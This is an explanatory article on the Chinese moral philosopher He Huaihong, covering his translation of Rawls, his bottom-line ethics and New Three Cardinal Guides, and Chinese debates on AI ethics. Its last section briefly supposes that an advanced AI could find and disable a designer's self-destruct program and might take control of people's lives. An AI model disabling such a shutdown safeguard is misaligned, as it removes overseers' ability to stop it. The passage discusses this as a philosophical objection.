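# He Huaihong: from social ethics to artificial intelligence

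## Who is He Huaihong, and how did he become an ethicist?

He Huaihong (何怀宏, born 1954; He is the family name) is a Chinese moral philosopher and social historian at Peking University in Beijing. In the 1980s he worked mainly as a translator of Western philosophy, and he helped translate the American philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) into Chinese. From the 1990s he published his own moral theory. Its core is bottom-line ethics (底线伦理), the view that morality should first secure a small set of basic duties that everyone must keep, whatever their ideals or beliefs. He has also written on how China chose its officials, on religion and, more recently, on technology and artificial intelligence.

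### Education and posts

His birth year places him in the generation that grew up during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), when Mao Zedong mobilised students as Red Guards against teachers, officials and traditional culture. Brookings, the Washington research institute that published his first book in English, *Social Ethics in a Changing China* (2015), writes of "the loss of education for an entire generation" in those years. The book includes an essay on the Red Guards, whose movement He describes in the subtitle as "Manipulated Rebellion and Youth Violence".

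He received his doctorate from Renmin University of China, also in Beijing, according to a University of British Columbia (UBC) profile that doesn't give the date. The same profile lists him as head of the ethics group in Peking University's philosophy department. He was a professor there by October 2014, when the Si-mian Institute for Advanced Studies in Humanities in Shanghai announced a lecture by him on social ethics in China's transition. The Berggruen Institute's *Huaihong He*, a profile of him as a 2019–2020 fellow, also lists him as a professor in the department. None of these sources mentions a retirement.

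Brookings calls He Huaihong one of the most influential ethicists in present-day China, though it is also the publisher of his book in English. Stephen Angle, who reviewed the book for *The China Quarterly*, thought its arguments deserved a broad audience, including readers who want to learn from China as well as about it.

### Why the 1980s had room for Western theory

At the book's launch in November 2015, He Huaihong said that over the twentieth century China had reversed its traditional values and taken on much from the Soviet Union, and that politics had "buried" morality. The market economy later buried it again, he said, and both times morality could not stand apart from the political or economic trend of the day. Brookings' *The Chinese Discourse on Moral Decay in the PRC* (2015) records his remarks.

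Students of ethics in the 1980s had a Confucian vocabulary that political campaigns had discredited, and an official one for judging conduct by its service to the revolution. Neither was much help in arguing about whether an institution was just. Academic contact with the West was opening up. In 1980 a delegation from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Peking University toured West Germany and invited the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to China, though he did not come until 2001. Students also had little Chinese work to build on. Liberal ideas reached China about a century ago, but Chow Po-chung (2021), in *羅爾斯與中國自由主義* (Rawls and Chinese Liberalism), judges that Chinese liberals have still not produced a classic of their own.

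The Berggruen Institute credits He Huaihong with ten major translations. He translated the best known, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, with He Baogang and Liao Shenbai, and China Social Sciences Press published it in Beijing in 1988. A Shanghai publisher issued a competing translation by Xie Yanguang in 1991, and the Beijing press issued a revised edition of the first in 2009. Chow dates Chinese readers' acquaintance with Rawls from the 1988 translation. In 2008, Premier Wen Jiabao echoed the book's opening line at a press conference, saying that if truth is the first virtue of systems of thought, fairness and justice are the first virtue of the socialist state.

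### What Rawls argued

Rawls's main opponent was utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best institutions are those that produce the most satisfaction overall. On that view, a large enough gain to some people can make up for a loss to others. Rawls held that justice gives each person a standing that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. *羅爾斯與自由主義傳統* (2003), an essay on his place in the liberal tradition, treats his opposition to utilitarianism as the key to his project. As an alternative, Rawls returned to the social contract of John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant. On this approach, principles are just if free and equal people would agree to them under fair conditions.

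Rawls described those conditions in a thought experiment, the *original position*. A group of rational parties meets to choose a public standard for judging a society's basic institutions. Each party tries to protect the interests of the citizen he or she represents, but a *veil of ignorance* hides who that citizen is, including the person's talents, family, beliefs, tastes and plan of life. *论罗尔斯两种正义论之间的不融贯*, a study of tensions between Rawls's domestic and international theories, notes that the parties do not know the society's natural and historical circumstances either. Someone who may turn out to be either a landlord or a tenant has no reason to press for rules that favour landlords. Because the choice will govern a whole life and the parties cannot calculate the odds, Rawls thought they would take particular care over the worst position they might end up in.

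He concluded that they would agree on two principles:

1. Every citizen has the same set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, speech and association and the right to take part in politics. The constitution protects these liberties, and they come first.
2. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if everyone has a fair and equal opportunity to reach the better positions, and only if the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

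An example shows how the last clause differs from utilitarianism. Suppose a society of two equally large groups can choose among three economic systems. The first gives each group 10 units of income, the second gives them 30 and 12, and the third gives them 50 and 8. If satisfaction rises in proportion to income, a utilitarian picks the third system, because its total of 58 is the highest. Under Rawls's second principle, the second system is the right choice, because the poorer group gets 12, more than under either alternative. The principle is therefore also incompatible with strict equality here, since each group would get only 10 under the first system. Under the first principle, no increase in income, even for the poorest, would justify taking away some citizens' freedom of conscience.

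Both principles rest on what Rawls called the priority of the right over the good. "Good" here means the satisfaction of a person's rational desires, and "right" means what the principles of justice permit. Chow gives the example of a man who takes great pleasure in enslaving others. The pleasure is a good for him, so a utilitarian has to count it, even if the victims' suffering outweighs it. Rawls doesn't count it at all, because the man had no claim to such a pleasure. People may pursue whatever aims they like within limits already set by the principles of justice.

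Rawls's claim that the right has priority over the good was hard to translate into Chinese. The philosopher Gan Yang, a critic of Rawls, rendered it as "rights (权利) take priority over goodness (善)", which makes Rawls seem to place individual entitlements above virtue. Chow objects that "right" here means moral rightness (正当), a wider notion than rights, and that "good" does not imply moral approval. He Huaihong saw this danger, and his own exposition, *正义原则的优先性* (The Priority of the Principles of Justice), starts by distinguishing justice, rightness, good, liberty, equality, power, rights and utility. He Huaihong's reason is that a reader who confuses these terms cannot understand what Rawls gives priority to.

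He still separated the right from the good in 2015, when he answered a question about universal values at Brookings. He doubted that people today could agree on anything fully universal about what is good, but he thought universal principles could determine which conduct is right or wrong.

### Nozick and the other side of the dispute

Rawls's Harvard colleague Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick argued that if people acquired their property fairly and exchanged it freely, the result is just, however unequal. He also argued that a state that taxes some citizens to improve the position of others violates the rights of those it taxes. He accepted only a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts.

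He Huaihong translated this book as well, so Chinese readers could check arguments about either Rawls or Nozick against his translations when a similar debate arose in China. From the 1990s, Chinese liberals argued with a "New Left" that was more critical of the market, and "liberalism" came to suggest a position closer to Nozick's than to Rawls's. Chow cites the philosopher Li Zehou, who in 1999 defined liberalism by private property, individual freedom, spontaneous markets and a government that does not interfere. When Chow published a series of articles on Rawls around 2012, the fiercest criticism came from self-described liberals, who feared that state action in the name of equality would end in the loss of freedom. Chow thinks they misread Rawls, whose first principle protects a wider range of liberties than the economic ones.

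Rawls also defended civil disobedience, which he defined as public, non-violent law-breaking by people who accept the legal consequences and hope to change a seriously unjust law or policy. In 2003 He Huaihong edited a collection of Western texts on the subject. Chow considers it one of the more important publications on a topic that mainland authors have had little freedom to discuss.

### From translation to Chinese history

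He's essays on Rawls suggest why exposition did not satisfy him permanently. In *正义原则的证明方法* (The Method of Proof for the Principles of Justice), he treats the whole of *A Theory of Justice* as a proof. He writes that many people could have reached similar conclusions, and some might have put them more vividly, but the hard part was making them precise and rationally convincing. But a proof needs premises that its readers share. In *平等的基本自由* (Equal Basic Liberties), he observes that Rawls's first principle causes little theoretical dispute in the West, where it is already common ground, but that in China it is a serious matter and easily misunderstood.

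Chow adds that Rawls asked how a democracy such as the United States could become fairer, and took for granted citizens with an adequate sense of justice and a long democratic tradition. Rawls offered almost nothing on how a society without these might acquire them. Chow therefore urges Chinese scholars to go beyond translating and introducing Western theory. He Huaihong had done so long before. According to the Berggruen Institute, he turned in the 1990s to writing on ethical principles and Chinese history, which produced *On Conscience* (良心论), his main work of moral theory. Another of his books, *Morality, God and Man* (道德·上帝与人), examines what religious belief means for modern society.

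Two historical works, *Hereditary Society* (世袭社会) and *Selection Society* (选举社会), use traditional ideas of justice to examine who could rise to high position in China's past, and how. In a hereditary society, rank and office pass down within noble families, while a selection society fills its offices by choosing individuals. The Chinese term *xuanju* (选举) now means "election", but He revives an older usage in which it refers to the selection of officials from above, at first through recommendation and later through written examinations. By his reckoning, this system lasted more than 2,000 years.

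He Huaihong sees a kind of justice in the imperial examinations. At Brookings he argued that humble origins did not bar a candidate, and that almost everyone had an equal chance of the highest offices if he did well in them. He cited the historian Ping-ti Ho, who studied social mobility under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1912). According to He Huaihong, Ho found that between 50 and nearly 70 per cent of successful candidates came from families that had produced no official for three generations. He Huaihong added that the Chinese social scientists Fei Xiaotong and Pan Guangdan had found more upward mobility in imperial China than in their own day.

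These figures show that officials did not simply hand their posts to their sons, but not that almost everyone had an equal opportunity. A family could own land and pay for years of tutoring without ever holding office, so the figures do not show how many candidates came from poor homes. Women could not sit the examinations at all. Measured against Rawls's second principle, the system comes closer to open competition than to fair opportunity, which would require that equally gifted children have similar prospects whatever their parents' means.

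Stapleton Roy, a former American ambassador to China, raised a different objection from the audience. Roy pointed out that one dynasty after another had declined into corruption and that traditional Chinese political thought had no concept of checks on power. He Huaihong largely agreed. He replied that the old order relied on the personal morality of officials and that nothing restrained the emperor, and he looked to the rule of law and democracy for a remedy. He still called China's tradition among the "least bad" in the world, adapting Winston Churchill's remark about democracy.

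The examinations ended in 1905, and He's chapter on that year in the English book is titled "The End of Traditional Chinese Society" (Brookings, 2016). The date matters to him as a moralist as well as a historian. In Washington, he described a traditional morality that required officials, but not ordinary people, to live like sages. When the examinations ended, China lost the institution that had produced the class held to this stricter standard.

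## What did he argue that everyone owes to everyone else?

He Huaihong argues that people owe one another the duties of a "bottom-line ethics", which are few enough for ordinary people to keep. He has made this case since the 1990s in *On Conscience*, essays and newspaper articles. In 2012 he restated it in Confucian terms as the New Three Cardinal Guides.

### Conscience without sagehood

Confucian thinking about conscience goes back to Mencius (fourth century BCE), who held that all people have the beginnings of goodness in them. His best-known evidence is that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity before thinking of reward or reputation. He identified these beginnings as compassion, shame, deference and the sense of right and wrong, and traced the virtues of benevolence, rightness, ritual and wisdom to them. Later Confucians thought people should cultivate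 these beginnings over a lifetime, with the goal of becoming a sage. Anyone could attempt this in principle, but few people had the leisure to study, so in practice the expectation fell on officials.

*On Conscience* is part of his effort to separate conscience from the ideal of sagehood. His English book has a chapter on the same theme, which Brookings lists as "A Chinese Theory of Conscience: The Contemporary Transformation of Traditional Morality". He keeps most of Mencius's psychology. In the English book's opening chapter, *New Principles* (2015), an edited version of a 2012 article, he still describes compassion as a possible source of all morality, and adds that shame may move some people more strongly. But a person striving for sagehood uses these feelings to begin long moral self-cultivation, whereas an ordinary citizen, on He's account, needs them to recognise a duty and act on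 it.

His reason for the change is equality. If people now have equal standing, he argues, they should also face equal moral expectations, and a standard for everyone has to be one that everyone can meet, but not everyone can become a sage. He Huaihong credits Kant with the underlying distinction between norms, which society may require of all its members, and higher values, which people may pursue as they choose.

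### What the bottom line contains

In June 2008 He Huaihong used a public scandal to explain where the moral bottom line lies. When an earthquake struck Sichuan the month before, a teacher, Fan Meizhong, fled his classroom ahead of his pupils and later published a defence of his conduct. Internet users condemned him almost unanimously, but after he debated a critic, Guo Songmin, on Phoenix Television, more people sympathised with Fan than with Guo. He Huaihong observed in *从范美忠风波看道德底线问题* (The Fan Meizhong Affair and the Question of the Moral Bottom Line) that each man demanded that the other respect a moral bottom line.

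He thought that the moral codes of all civilisations already shared the core of a moral bottom line: do not kill, rob or deceive. He also stated this core positively, as letting people live, and live with dignity, and letting them speak and be heard as equals. He added the basic requirements of each occupation and a duty to give some help to a person one sees in danger. He wrote that a fuller list would have to come from the widest and most equal discussion possible, because the way people agree on the bottom line must itself respect it.

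He distinguishes a duty from a higher ideal by how other people may respond when someone falls short. They may criticise and condemn a person who neglects a duty. They admire a person who performs a noble act, but can generally forgive one who does not. His example is giving one's life to save somebody else's, which he considers a virtue worth encouraging but unsuitable as a duty for everyone.

On this test, an ordinary office worker who ran out first would probably have escaped moral condemnation. But Fan was a teacher with some responsibility for protecting his pupils, who were often minors, and he did almost nothing for them. He Huaihong also objected to Fan's later defence, because its general justification implied that Fan would do the same again and that others might too. He Huaihong made some allowance for the suddenness of an earthquake, in which people often act on instinct, whereas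 passengers on the slowly sinking *Titanic* had a little time to think. Even so, he thought that instinct partly reflects habit, and that a teacher with a strong sense of responsibility would probably have shouted a warning before running.

Guo kept interrupting Fan, called him a "bastard" and a "beast", and at one point walked out. He Huaihong thought this broke the duty to let others speak. He concluded that people should mainly judge conduct and be slow to condemn a whole person or guess at motives.

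### Why these duties come first

In *New Principles* he reaches a similar list by a different route. The golden rule, in its Confucian form, is not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself. It requires a basic equality between oneself and others. From this he derives the instruction to treat people as people, and from that the bans on killing, stealing, lying and sexual violence. The derivation is only a few lines long, and he presents the whole proposal as an outline that still needs full arguments.

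At Brookings in 2015 he gave a more practical reason for putting duties before ideals. He said that a society's most urgent moral task is to prevent the worst from happening, including its own collapse, while individuals remain free to pursue a higher way of life. This order matches Rawls's priority of the right over the good, which He Huaihong had previously explained, but he also appeals to a century of Chinese upheaval.

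He thinks people of different beliefs can share the bottom line because they already share much of it. He argues in *New Principles* that every civilisation, religion and legal code contains the intuitions that nobody may kill the innocent and that people need a basic social order to reduce danger. He concedes that such principles are "very limited, very primitive" but thinks a foundation should be.

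Societies agree on a ban on killing the innocent, but they have disagreed about who counts as innocent and whose life the ban protects. Equality is even harder to find in every traditional code. He Huaihong writes that ancient Chinese thinkers did not require equality before the law, and he calls the equal and independent form of justice a modern conception. People of many faiths may accept this conception today, but his historical evidence supports the prohibitions better than it supports applying them equally.

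Cheng Li, who directed Brookings' China centre and chaired the conversation with He Huaihong, asked whether minimum standards were too low, and whether He Huaihong had lowered them because officials had become too corrupt to meet higher ones. He Huaihong did not answer directly. He turned to the anti-corruption campaign and argued that reform should begin with the political class.

His other statements contain a reply to this charge. The bottom line lowers the old standard for officials, who were expected to be sages, but raises the much lower standard for everyone else. It also includes the duties of each occupation, so an official who takes bribes falls below it even if he has never killed or robbed anyone. He Huaihong says people in power should accept more duties than other citizens, so "minimum" cannot mean the same duties for everyone. The charge has more force against his treatment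 of generosity and self-sacrifice, because he hopes people will go beyond the minimum but holds that society may not demand it.

### The New Three Cardinal Guides

Under the old Three Cardinal Guides, the ruler guides the subject (君为臣纲), the father guides the son (父为子纲) and the husband guides the wife (夫为妻纲). Confucians paired them with five "constants", which can mean either five relationships or five virtues. Chinese critics have attacked the guides and constants for about a century as an obstacle to progress. He Huaihong instead credits them with having held Chinese civilisation together, but he thinks a republic needs different ones. He keeps the word *gang* (纲), "guide" or "guideline", to signal that he means fundamental principles.

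The principle that "the people guide government" (民为政纲) holds that citizens are the source and owners of political power, and that those who govern must answer to them. He Huaihong insists on distinguishing the few who hold power from the many who do not, even in a democracy, because a ruler who claims to be the people can tyrannise in their name. At a basic level, the principle requires government to serve the people's welfare and respond to their will. At a higher level, it requires constitutional democracy, in which citizens can monitor their rulers and replace them peacefully.

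In He Huaihong's scheme, bottom-line ethics falls under the principle that rightness guides persons (义为人纲). This principle covers the duties people have simply as persons, regardless of rank, and also the duties of citizens and of particular professions.

He Huaihong's principle that "life guides things" (生为物纲) covers the whole natural world but binds only human beings, since only they have the capacity to reason that moral agency requires. He summarizes what it requires of them as survival or coexistence. He links the principle to the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination text that praises the giving of life, and to old rules against using fine-meshed fishing nets and felling trees out of season.

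The guides are part of a larger scheme, and the Chinese name 新纲常 literally means "new guides and constants". He Huaihong compares it with the old one as follows:

| | Old ethics | New ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Guides | Ruler over subject; father over son; husband over wife | People over government; rightness over persons; life over things |
| Five relationships | Ruler and subject; father and son; husband and wife; elder and younger brother; friends | Humanity and nature; groups, including nations; individuals and the state; individuals with one another, especially strangers; family and friends |
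| Five virtues | Benevolence, rightness, ritual, wisdom, faithfulness | The same five, reinterpreted |
| Objects of reverence | Heaven, earth, ruler, family, teacher | Heaven, earth, country, family, teacher |

He keeps the five virtues, Mencius's account of moral feeling, and respect for ancestors and teachers. He drops obedience based on birth or sex and takes the family out of the guides. Four of the five old relationships were private ties, but only one of the new ones is. The relationship with strangers has a precedent in Taiwan, where people debated during the "economic miracle" years whether to add a sixth relationship to the Confucian five, linking people who do not know each other.

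He Huaihong says he looks for the principles behind the old principles. Under the rule that subjects obey rulers, for example, he finds a concern for peace, continuity and the protection of life. He argues that ancient writers mistook monarchy, which was one way of serving these ends, for an eternal principle. This method works well for the protection of life but less well for democracy. The classics call the people the root of the country, but he admits that the old first guide shut them out of government. He defends popular consent by appealing to the dominant trend of modern society, so the most important of his changes owes more to modern politics than to the Confucian texts.

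### The child in Foshan

He Huaihong opens *New Principles* with a list of social failures, among them the death of Yueyue, a two-year-old girl in Foshan, in Guangdong province. On 13 October 2011 two vehicles struck her, one after the other, in a market. Some 18 people walked past her, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China and 'uncommon' acts of goodness*, and a camera recorded it. Chen Xianmei, a 57-year-old trash collector, then dragged her to the side of the road and shouted for help. Yueyue died a few days later. He Huaihong calls such cases the shame of Chinese society but denies that they prove a moral collapse. He believes that people still feel compassion, but that other influences have weakened it until it no longer governs their conduct.

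The criteria he set out in 2008 can be applied to the case, though he does not work through it in the chapter. The drivers had the plainest duty, which was not to harm her and, once they had, to stop. The passers-by had not injured her, so they can be judged only on the duty to give some help to a person in danger. A passer-by could have met it by warning the traffic, calling an ambulance or shouting for someone else to come. None of this needed medical skill or much courage. Someone who simply walked on did less than the minimum, and others may fairly condemn that conduct.

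Chen did roughly what the duty required. Duncan Hewitt writes in *China debates its "moral compass"* (2011) that she did "what anyone might have done", although it was far more than most others did that day. Personal virtue would begin with greater sacrifices, such as running in front of a moving truck to shield the child or paying for her treatment. Such acts deserve honour in He's ethics, but a passer-by who called an ambulance and stayed out of the road would have done nothing wrong.

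At Brookings, He Huaihong said that many people in China do not dare to help up an elderly person who has fallen, because they may end up paying the medical bills. Some people fake injuries to extort money from their rescuers. This fear may limit how much help one can demand of a stranger, but it hardly excuses not phoning for help.

The law did not require more either. In *拿什么救助生命,道德还是法律?* (What Can Save a Life, Morality or Law?), published two weeks after the accident, the lawyer Xu Zongxin explained that Chinese criminal law punished a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to act or had caused the danger, and that bystanders had no general duty to rescue. Xu thought criminal punishment would be justified if a bystander knew that a victim might die without help and walked away to avoid trouble. He Huaihong's bottom line supports moral condemnation of that bystander, but does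 not settle whether the state should prosecute.

### Decay or awakening?

At the November 2015 launch of *Social Ethics in a Changing China: Moral Decay or Ethical Awakening?*, He Huaihong argued that Chinese society lacked basic trust and kindness. He said that people disbelieved the government even when it told the truth, and that officials took any dissent as a threat to overthrow them.

Cheng Li suggested that the talk of decay might be mistaken, since Chinese thinkers had made the same complaint almost 3,000 years ago and again around 1919. Li added that public concern about ethics might itself be a sign of awakening. He Huaihong granted that intellectuals are always dissatisfied, and that Confucius's age looks fairly good in retrospect. But he maintained that the damage done by politics and then by the market made the present crisis different. He looked mainly to civil society for an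 awakening. He doubted that the government could produce virtue by publishing 24 "core values", and admitted that he, an ethicist, could not remember all eight items on an earlier official list.

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, saw the beginnings of a moral rebirth instead. He pointed to the growth of religious groups and charitable donations. A colleague's figure showed donations rising from nothing to more than $13 billion in 2012, which Pei estimated was about 0.2 per cent of national income. Growth from zero reflects rising incomes as well as virtue. Pei also described an online campaign in which citizens photographed children begging in the street, which he said had saved about 3,000 of them. He argued more broadly that people tend to choose well once they are free to do so, and he therefore considered one-party rule the biggest obstacle to moral recovery.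 He also argued that the Communist Party benefits from moral collapse, because it gives the party a reason for harsh rule and makes opponents easier to buy off.

Yunxiang Yan, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, spoke of a transformation, rejecting both "decay" and "rebirth". Yan said that China used to be a society of acquaintances, and that the best and worst of the new conduct both occur between strangers. Sellers of unsafe food, for example, did not sell it to people they knew. People disagree about other conduct, such as when rural women moved to the cities and divorced their husbands. Some saw a moral crisis, but Yan asked from whose perspective it was one. Yan warned that reformers who seek a single new moral consensus usually want to impose their own. This could be an objection to a new set of cardinal guides, but Yan later said that he was mostly criticizing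 government-directed moral reform, and that He's proposal could be a "very healthy and functional approach" to diversity.

Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, presented survey evidence that fits poorly with He Huaihong's diagnosis. After statistical adjustments, he and his co-authors found that trust in other people in China was comparable to that in France, Spain and South Korea. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they trusted the central authorities, though Yang acknowledged that people may not answer that question freely. About 60 per cent trusted local authorities, and trust was lower among people whose land the authorities had taken. His analysis also indicated that political trust affects trust between citizens. Like He Huaihong, Yang concluded that repairing social trust depends on better politics.

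Several speakers therefore questioned whether moral principles can work without institutional reform. Stapleton Roy did so in his objection about unchecked power. Pei argued from his study of 260 corruption cases, each involving several officials, that collusion is inevitable when a political elite controls great wealth without institutional limits. Xu Wu of Arizona State University asked how China could escape moral decline while the party remained in power and its official history remained untruthful. He Huaihong took Xu's question together with several others and did not answer it.

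He largely accepted the criticism as it applied to institutions in general. He told Cheng Li that institutions built on principles of justice would achieve more than dismissing corrupt officials one by one. In *New Principles* he expects democracy and the rule of law, the remedy he gave Roy, to also separate political power from wealth and fame. His first guide is a demand on institutions, so he does not offer personal morality as a substitute for reform. He does not explain how those who hold power would come to accept limits on it. Yang thought an ethicist had no obligation to do so.

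As a smaller first step, He Huaihong proposes changing what officials are called. Confucius said that government should begin by "rectifying names", so that words match reality. He Huaihong objects to calling officials "public servants" because the phrase disguises the real power they hold. He would call them "officials", define their power strictly and hold them responsible for how they use it.

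## How did he come to write about technology and AI, and what does he say?

He Huaihong took up technology and AI in the late 2010s, after three decades of work on Western political philosophy, Chinese history and ordinary moral duties. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank with a research centre at Peking University, made him a fellow for 2019–2020. Its profile of him lists his recent interests as ethics in the high-tech era, civilization and desire, and war and peace, but does not give his reasons for the change. His chapter on AI came out in March 2020, in a collection that grew out of the centre's meetings.

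### The dialogues at Peking University

Many Chinese philosophers turned to AI at about the same time. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that mentioned ethics about 15 times. Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (The Current State of AI Ethics Research in China), dates the growth of Chinese work on AI ethics from that plan. Hou's survey, which is selective and covers work up to January 2021, does not discuss He Huaihong.

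The Berggruen centre began its dialogues between philosophers and AI scientists late that year. It co-hosted a meeting on 27 December 2017, described in the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*. Chen Xiaoping, whose team at the University of Science and Technology of China built the humanoid robot Jia Jia, gave the main lecture. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang replied by asking whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them. Zhao thought AI might provide for everyone's welfare but weaken the ties between people, and he considered its use in weapons the most dangerous threat. More than 40 people attended, but the Institute does not name He Huaihong among them, so the first firm date for his part in the project is that of his fellowship.

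A larger workshop followed in late March of 2018 or 2019, where sixteen scholars spoke. According to the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, participants worried about biased algorithms, cyberattacks and great powers dominating AI. They took it as a fact that AI could not yet threaten human existence, and described its applications as still very limited. That description of its applications is out of date. In October 2026 the computer scientist He Jifeng (何积丰) told a scientific forum that AI could do more and more of the work that only professional researchers used to do, as 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026) reported.

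The Institute put four questions to the scientists and philosophers in these dialogues:

1. What is the core of human nature, and is it changing?
2. What ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between humans and machines?
3. If AI is to learn human values, which ones?
4. Where should Chinese philosophy go next?

Bing Song, who directs the Institute's China centre, edited the resulting book, *Intelligence and Wisdom* (智慧与智能). It has more than 300 pages, and its 17 contributors include Zhao, Chen and Stephen Angle, who had reviewed He Huaihong's English book.

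### Back to the Axial Age

He Huaihong called his chapter 回到轴心时代思考人工智能, literally "Returning to the Axial Age to Think about Artificial Intelligence". The Axial Age is the German philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BCE, when lasting traditions of thought arose in China, India, the Near East and Greece. It was the age of Confucius, the Buddha, Hebrew prophets and early Greek philosophers. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the Berggruen Institute's announcement of the book, translates the chapter title as "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age", which makes the return sound more like a thought experiment.

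Several other contributors name a particular tradition in their titles, such as Gan Chunsong, who writes from a Confucian perspective, and Gai Fei, who connects AI with Daoist religion. The Axial Age covers Greece and the Near East as well as China, so He's frame does not commit him to a specifically Chinese answer. Of the Institute's questions, it best suits the one about human nature, because the thinkers of that period said a great deal about what a human being is and how to live. The announcement lists the chapter without summarising it, so the title shows where he starts but not what he concludes about machines that surpass human intelligence or how far to restrict them.

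How much can such old ideas contribute? JeeLoo Liu made a detailed attempt in 2017 to turn one Axial Age text, the *Analects* of Confucius, into rules for robots. As Hou explains, Liu takes a rule from each of three virtues:

- **Loyalty (忠):** a robot must first of all fulfil the role that people have assigned to it.
- **Reciprocity (恕):** it must not do what other people would find most objectionable if it has another option.
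- **Humanity (仁):** within those limits, it must help people who are trying to improve morally and refuse to help with wrongdoing.

Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot driver would divert it, because that is part of a driver's role. A robot bystander would do nothing, and no robot would push a person off a bridge to stop the trolley. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car would protect its passengers first. Liu considers this an advantage over a utilitarian car, which might sacrifice its passengers to save more people and which few customers would buy.

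Wu Tongli objected in 2020 that Liu had oversimplified both the moral situations and the Confucian virtues. There might be good reason, for example, for a car to prioritize a child in the road over its passengers. Wu also argued that loyalty, reciprocity and humanity concern a person's changing relations with a community and lose most of their meaning as fixed rules. Fang Xudong added, also in 2020, that putting the assigned role first could make a robot morally indifferent. Fang cited Mencius's example of a child about to fall into a well. A robot without rescue duties could let the child fall and still obey Liu's first rule.

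These objections apply to attempts to extract a rulebook from ancient thought, not to every use of it. A philosopher can use the same texts to ask what people should want from machines, but that leaves most of the work to engineers and legislators.

### Neither a person nor a thing?

People owe duties to other people, and they generally use things. Anyone developing an ethics of human–machine relations has to decide whether AI belongs with people, with things, or in a category of its own. He Huaihong's fellow contributor Chen Xiaoping found some evidence for a separate category in experiments with the robot Jia Jia, which participants clearly felt was neither a person nor a thing. Chen wrote in 2020 that most people do not much care whether a robot's emotions are real. He asked whether society should accept or correct this attitude.

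The experiments show how people experience a robot, not what the robot is. Duan Weiwen argued in 2017 that the AI of the time only imitated the functions of an agent and had no will or self-awareness. Duan called it a "quasi-subject" and objected to picturing humans on one side and AI on the other. Duan's account involves at least four parties: whoever controls the system, the system itself, its designers and its ordinary users. If a care robot injures a patient, this means asking separately what the designer and the controller did wrong, which seems more useful than asking whether to blame the robot.

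Dai Yibin proposed in 2020 that an intelligent robot could become a moral patient, meaning a being whose treatment matters morally whether or not it has duties of its own, even though the robot has no mental states. The robot must either have mastered language and engage actively with people, as a care robot might with an elderly person, or people must have formed a meaningful relationship with it. Machines have since come much closer to meeting the first condition. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, explains its reasoning to users. If Dai is right, moral standing depends partly on how people relate to a machine, so a lonely user's attachment could help to create it. Critics could reasonably reply that such attachment is evidence about the user rather than about the machine's moral standing.

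Peng Guoxiang went further in 2020 and argued that people should regard a conscious AI as a humanlike creature and a possible friend. Peng thinks the fear of AI presupposes that human beings must be its masters. Li Jianhua takes nearly the opposite position in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024), arguing that ethical relations and laws belong only to human beings and that even a super AI would not overturn them. But Li's conclusion is about ethics, and a system could still take control of people's lives without becoming a member of their moral community.

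### Could anyone limit what machines can do?

In 2016, Du Yanyong proposed that designers build ethics into AI products, that society restrict the fields in which people use them, and that their level of intelligence be capped. Du's reason was that AI brings unpredictable risks even if it never surpasses human beings.

The cap is the most radical of these limits and the hardest to define. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) (AI Legislation in China), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, distinguishes 能, the capability to do things, from 智, intelligence or wisdom. It traces many of AI's risks to a mismatch between the two, and criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation for treating AI as a single kind of thing. A system can far exceed people at one task and fail at another, so a legislator would have to choose which abilities to cap. In 2016 a government could have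 set a cap above anything AI could do, and nobody would have lost a tool, but a cap that kept machines below expert level today would take away some of the research abilities that He Jifeng described.

Fang Xudong raised a conceptual objection to Liu's robot ethics, though not to Du. Fang argued that to guarantee a robot never acts on its own idea of what is good, people would have to keep its intelligence so low that it would be a mere machine. Supporters of a cap can accept this, because a machine that reads scans or schedules trains is useful whether or not it counts as "artificial intelligence". But they cannot also promise the benefits of a highly intelligent system.

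Zhao Tingyang's 2018 proposal applies to a more advanced system. He feared that an AI able to invent its own language and reflect on its whole system would be like a god, and that human beings would lose their place in the world. He wanted designers to install a self-destruct program in advance. But an AI that can examine its whole system could presumably find that program and might disable it, so the safeguard is more credible for weaker systems.

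Wang Tian'en, who also considers AI a possible threat to humanity's existence, doubted in 2020 that designers could solve the problem by giving machines human values. People already struggle to decide which values they should hold themselves. Wang hoped that a future super AI could help with such problems, but people would then have to trust the system before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

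Chen Xiaoping did not want to slow the industry down at all. In 2019 he said that there was no firm evidence that AI would rule humanity, and that only further development could solve a new industry's problems, so delay would just postpone the solutions. This argument is plausible for faults such as biased algorithms, which engineers can find and repair after release, but it is weaker where the first serious failure could be irreversible.

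Even a well-designed limit has to hold in every country able to build advanced AI. Zhao made this point in 2017, when he called for new boundaries on AI weapons and perhaps a worldwide agreement. He favoured a global political order he calls the Tianxia system, after the old Chinese term for "all under heaven", in which a global power would restrain high-risk actions, but no such power exists. Chinese leaders have at least said they want common rules. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss rules within the United Nations, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American AI safety organisation.

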